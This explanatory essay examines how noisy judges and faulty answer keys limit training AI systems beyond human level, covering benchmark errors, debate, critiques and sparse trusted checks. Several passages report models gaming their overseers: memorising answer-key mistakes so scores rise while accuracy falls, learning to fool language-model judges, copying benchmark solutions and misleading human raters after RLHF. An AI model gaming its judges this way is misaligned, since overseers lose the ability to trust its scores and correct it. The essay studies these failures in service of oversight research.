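One view is that random errors in human feedback do no more harm at or beyond human level than below it. If a judge marks answers right or wrong and errs at random on 5% of them, every difference between models' average scores shrinks to 0.9 of its true size, so the better model still scores higher on average. Only bias can keep the worse model ahead however many answers the judge marks. The opposing view is that a correct average doesn't help if there are too few marks to estimate it accurately. Excellent answers differ so little that the judge's errors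 hide the differences, so a nearly perfect model needs a judge who is even closer to perfect.

### Random errors and small improvements

Which view is right depends on whether the errors affect both competitors alike. Suppose two systems answer the same yes-or-no questions, and the better one avoids half of the other's mistakes without making new ones. The table shows how many questions it takes for the better system's expected lead to be twice the lead's typical random variation.

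| Error rates of the two systems | No marking errors | One answer key, 5% of it wrong | A judge who errs separately on 5% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 36 | 45 | 83 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 796 | 984 | about 19,600 |

A faulty answer key adds only about a quarter to the number of questions needed to tell the two systems apart, at either level. If both systems are right and the key is wrong, both lose the mark and the gap between them doesn't change. A judge who marks each answer separately may reject only one of two right answers, which creates a false difference. When the systems err 1% and 0.5% of the time, real differences appear on 1 question in 200 and false ones on about 19 in 200, so the judge's errors multiply the number of questions needed by 25.

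Reinforcement learning seems to follow the same pattern. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing the marks for a whole group of answers did less harm than reversing single marks at the same rate. The equations of Rad and colleagues predict that false negatives delay the last improvements most. Even unbiased feedback may therefore need to become more accurate as a system approaches perfection, unless there is far more of it.

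### When the answer key makes more mistakes than the system

Suppose 5% of an answer key is wrong at random, and a system answers 1,000 of the yes-or-no questions it covers. The system and the key disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong.

| System's error rate | Disagreements | System wrong | Key wrong | Share that is the key's fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 230 | 190 | 40 | 17% |
| 5% | 95 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
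| 1% | 59 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |
| 0% | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100% |

When the system is exactly as accurate as the person who wrote the answer key, errors in the key cause half of the disagreements between the system and the key. Nothing else changes suddenly at that point, and the share caused by the key keeps growing as the system improves.

This need not stop learning. A system that goes from 1% errors to none still agrees with the key on nine more questions, and if the key's errors are random, the system learns nothing from them that carries over to new questions. But a perfect system scores only 950 out of 1,000, while one that also copies every mistake in the key scores 1,000. Copying those mistakes accounts for 22% of the marks that the system with 20% errors could still gain, and 85% for the system with 1% errors.

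A system that sees the same questions repeatedly can memorise and reproduce the mistakes in the answer key. If the mistakes follow a pattern, it can also predict them on new questions. Training then rewards it mainly for learning what the key's author believes, and its true accuracy may fall while its score rises.

By the same arithmetic, a strong system is useful for repairing the key. Someone who reviews the 59 questions where the system with 1% errors disagrees with the key will find 49 or 50 of the key's 50 mistakes, whereas reviewing 59 questions at random would turn up about three. This stops working once the system has learned to copy the mistakes, because it then no longer disagrees with the key on those questions.

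### Judges make more mistakes on better answers

The discussion so far has assumed that the judge's error rate stays fixed as the system improves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Variation in Verification*. They used 15 language models as both writers and judges on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges had to decide whether each solution was right without an answer key.

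On this study's mathematics problems, the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. These are the figures Gupta and Joshi cite. The comparison included only problems that every writer had sometimes got wrong, so the drop wasn't simply due to the stronger writer failing on harder problems. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves, made basic arithmetic errors or gave no final answer. Stronger ones tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

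Even if the judge accepted every right answer, its J would be only 0.68 for the weaker writer and 0.17 for the stronger one. If the errors were random, the stronger writer's answers would need 16 times as many judgments, because the signal is a quarter as strong. But the errors are probably not random, because a model can learn to argue coherently from a false starting point.

Judges also reject more correct answers when problems are hard. Gupta and Joshi report this study's rates as 49.0% for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections followed a mistake in its own solution. Such rejections are a serious obstacle to training beyond the judge's level, because the answers most worth reinforcing are those the judge couldn't have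 found.

On hard mathematics problems, judges' balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65, however good they were at solving problems. Balanced accuracy is the average of the rates at which a judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, so this corresponds to a J of about 0.3. On hard reasoning questions, balanced accuracy fell below 0.5, which makes J negative. With only three or four options, a judge that has picked a wrong one rejects the right answer and accepts any answer that repeats its mistake.

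A better judge didn't always help. When the writer was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o helped select answers barely more than a judge with 7 billion parameters did, and neither helped much. Strong writers' errors also reduced the accuracy of judges that reasoned at length before deciding, but by less.

These tests compared different writers, not one model as it improved. The evidence from training is thinner, but it supports the same conclusion. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't actually meet rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. In another experiment, the model was rewarded for matching its own most common answer, and the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about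 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. Human judges may be affected too, since Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that participants accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF.

### Faulty tests for the strongest systems

In 2026, developers learned how many errors their hardest tests contained. FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed them, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. A second review of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives the original estimate of the error rate as 7%.

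Both figures were far too low. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a review with AI assistance had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones in the revised version released that June, or 42% of the original 350. Some of the corrections may not have changed an answer. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the errors, since 38% of the problems in the hardest tier were corrected or removed, compared with 43% elsewhere.

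The news aggregator Backlist reports that scores rose after the corrections but the ranking of systems stayed broadly the same. We would expect this if most errors lowered every system's score by the same amount. A faulty answer key can therefore rank systems fairly well while badly understating how good they are.

In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix faults in real software, and tests check their repairs. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that its models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The company withdrew that recommendation after estimating, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. A separate audit, described on the forum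 LessWrong in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, classified 15% to 24% of the benchmark's tasks as unsolvable.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to all of SWE-bench Verified, because the auditors checked problems that models had failed. They confirmed faults in at least 16% of the full set. We would expect faults to be concentrated in the problems models failed, because, as in the answer-key example, most of a strong system's disagreements with the key come from errors in the key.

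The coding tests also show how copying a faulty key can raise a model's score. According to the LessWrong audit, some tests accept only the exact class names that the original programmers chose. A model can't work out these names from the task, but it can pass if it has memorised the original repair. OpenAI found that SWE-bench Verified was increasingly contaminated, meaning models had seen its problems in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied solutions to SWE-bench Pro tasks from the projects' own records.

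All of these are tests of models, and developers may check their training data either more or less carefully than these tests were checked. Still, if experts' best estimate of their own error rate on FrontierMath was 5% to 7%, similar estimates for other difficult material deserve little trust.

### How systems have passed human level

In Go, the rules determine who has won, so feedback on the result is exact. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. In 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

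DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network improved faster at first and was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day and went on to reach a higher level of play.

The rules of Go give accurate feedback on who won, but the result is weak evidence of how good any one of the game's 200 or so moves was. AlphaGo Zero got more detailed feedback by using computation to search ahead in each position. The search usually found a better move than the network's first guess, and the network then learned to choose that move immediately. A successor, AlphaZero, did the same in chess.

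Exact feedback corrects a system only in situations that come up during training. For example, researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in over 97% of games by steering it into unusual positions, and people could learn the same strategy.

Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, gives nearly exact feedback in mathematics. AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, learned by reinforcement learning on proofs that Lean had checked, and solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. But Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that reported 4,833 faults in five collections of Lean problems, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

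A test built on unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős has the same weakness. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a checker that resists attempts to cheat. Formal versions already existed for 50 of the 68 problems. AI translated the other 18 into Lean, and the organisers warn that errors may remain. Checking one statement is much easier than checking a long proof, so Lean greatly reduces the need for human judgment but doesn't remove it.

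Ordinary written proofs still depend on human referees. First Proof, a project that sets research problems for AI, counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to fix. Scientific American reports that some answers were borderline, which left the final scores slightly uncertain.

Forecasters can learn from real outcomes, which are noisy but unbiased. The noise makes small improvements very hard to detect. About 84 questions were enough to detect the 20-point error of the forecaster who always said 90% for events with a 70% chance. Detecting a 5-point error takes about 1,300 questions, and a 1-point error takes about 34,000. Past events can supply that many outcomes immediately, but a language model may already have read how they turned out.

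Weather forecasting has enough recorded outcomes to train a model on. In 2023, DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on 39 years of weather records, beat the leading conventional forecasting system on about 90% of the measures compared. Those records combine measurements with a physical model's output, so even they can contain systematic errors.

It is hard to find a clear case in which human judgments alone made a system better than the best people at a demanding task. The chess models that surpassed the weak players they learned from still played far below master level. Goldberg's formulas may be the closest example, but they improved on the clinicians mainly by removing inconsistency from a simple judgment. AlphaGo began with human games but then learned from wins and losses rather than from human judgments.

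The record shows that an exact or unbiased check is enough for training beyond human level in some fields, but it is only weak evidence that such a check is always necessary. Developers use exact checks where they have them, and without an independent test a superhuman system would be hard to recognise, since people could mistake its best answers for errors.

### Training on easier tasks

People can label easy problems accurately, so one substitute for a superhuman judge is to train a model only on easy problems and hope that the skill carries over to hard ones. In 2024, Hase and colleagues tested this with models of up to 70 billion weights, on questions ranging from primary-school science to university subjects. Training on easy questions typically improved performance on hard questions by 70% to 100% as much as training on hard questions did. Easy questions could even be the better choice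 when hard ones cost more to label or their labels contained more errors.

Another approach is to train the judge on easy problems and then use it on harder ones. Sun and colleagues (2024) tried this with mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty. They trained reward models on the three easiest levels, then used them to choose among solutions to the harder problems and to train models on those problems, with good results. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama note in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) that this approach relies on evaluation being easier than solving.

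Both studies support spending money on accurate labels for easier tasks. But the models had probably learned much of the harder material in pre-training, and people could already answer the hard questions, so neither study tested a task on which no person can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A rule that people apply correctly to easy cases may also fail on harder ones, and accurate labels for the easy cases would not reveal the failure.

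### Critiques and debates

Help may let a judge evaluate an answer she couldn't evaluate alone. Researchers often measure this with sandwiching, which Mallen and Belrose describe. In sandwiching, people who lack some expertise or information supervise a capable model, and the researchers, who have the right answers, check how well the supervisors did.

In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, people who saw a model's criticisms of a summary found about 50% more flaws in it. A critic can help a judge notice a mistake she would recognise once it was pointed out, but it helps less when recognising the mistake is the hard part.

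In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Language-model judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, which suggests that the truth was easier to defend.

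The debaters could support their claims with quotations that a program had checked against the story, so the judges had some reliable evidence. Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on more kinds of tasks. Debate again helped judges who lacked access to a text, but gave mixed results when the judges were simply weaker at the subject, as in mathematics. The second case is more like a person judging a superhuman system.

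A judge is also more likely to be fooled when a model is trained against it than in a single test. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 experiment in which models learned to exploit simple language-model judges of every size tested. Judges that reasoned at length seemed to resist this better, but the trained model's answers also fooled the stronger judge that the researchers used to measure real quality. Better assistance may therefore delay exploitation and make it harder to notice.

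### Experts who can only rule answers out

A heart specialist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. Yin and colleagues use such judgments to measure a system whose answers no single expert can check. Each question has K possible answers, each in a different expert's field. A randomly chosen expert says whether the answer in her field is right. If she says no, that rules out one answer.

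A right answer always avoids the option that the expert has correctly ruled out. A wrong answer hits it with a probability of 1/(K − 1), because each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. If the system avoids the ruled-out option on a share q of questions, its accuracy is therefore

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The estimate is correct on average, but each verdict contains less information than a full answer. Matching the precision of one ordinary label takes

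1 + (K − 2)/A

verdicts. That is about four for four options and 70% accuracy, but 71 for 16 options and 20% accuracy.

On a set of medical examination questions, 300 ordinary labels and 900 ruled-out options together produced an estimated accuracy of 91.9% for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, close to the 92.7% it scored on the full answer key. With only a few hundred financial reports and 16 industries to choose from, estimates from ruled-out options alone varied too much to be useful. Ruled-out options can also help improve systems. Yin and colleagues used them to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining language models, and the resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones on three tests.

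Yin and colleagues generated the verdicts in these experiments from the answer keys, without using experts, so the verdicts contained no mistakes. Mistakes by real experts would matter a great deal for a nearly perfect system. If 2% of the ruled-out options were actually correct, a perfect system would appear to be 94% accurate with four options and only 70% accurate with 16. The method replaces broad expertise with narrow expertise, but each expert must be more accurate as the system improves. The right answer must also be on the list, so the method excludes discoveries that nobody has thought of.

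### Occasional trusted checks

A developer who can get only a few reliable checks has to decide where to use them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models learned from their own most common answers, a method that often collapses. Providing correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

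Another experiment used Lean as the occasional check, rewarding the model's most common answer only if Lean could verify a proof of it. Averaged over nine tests, one model trained this way scored 35.40, compared with 35.56 for training on the correct answers. This worked even though the system that translated answers into Lean and proved them had a precision of only 84.5%.

Sparse checks work less well against an error that a model has already learned to exploit, such as the reward for the word "python" in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

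For a superhuman system, a trusted check might be a laboratory experiment, a formal proof or weeks of work by several specialists. These checks are most efficient when used on disagreements between the system and its usual judge, because at least one of them must be wrong. But the two can also agree on a wrong answer, especially after the system has learned what the judge rates highly. Some checks therefore have to be used on a random sample of the answers they agree on.
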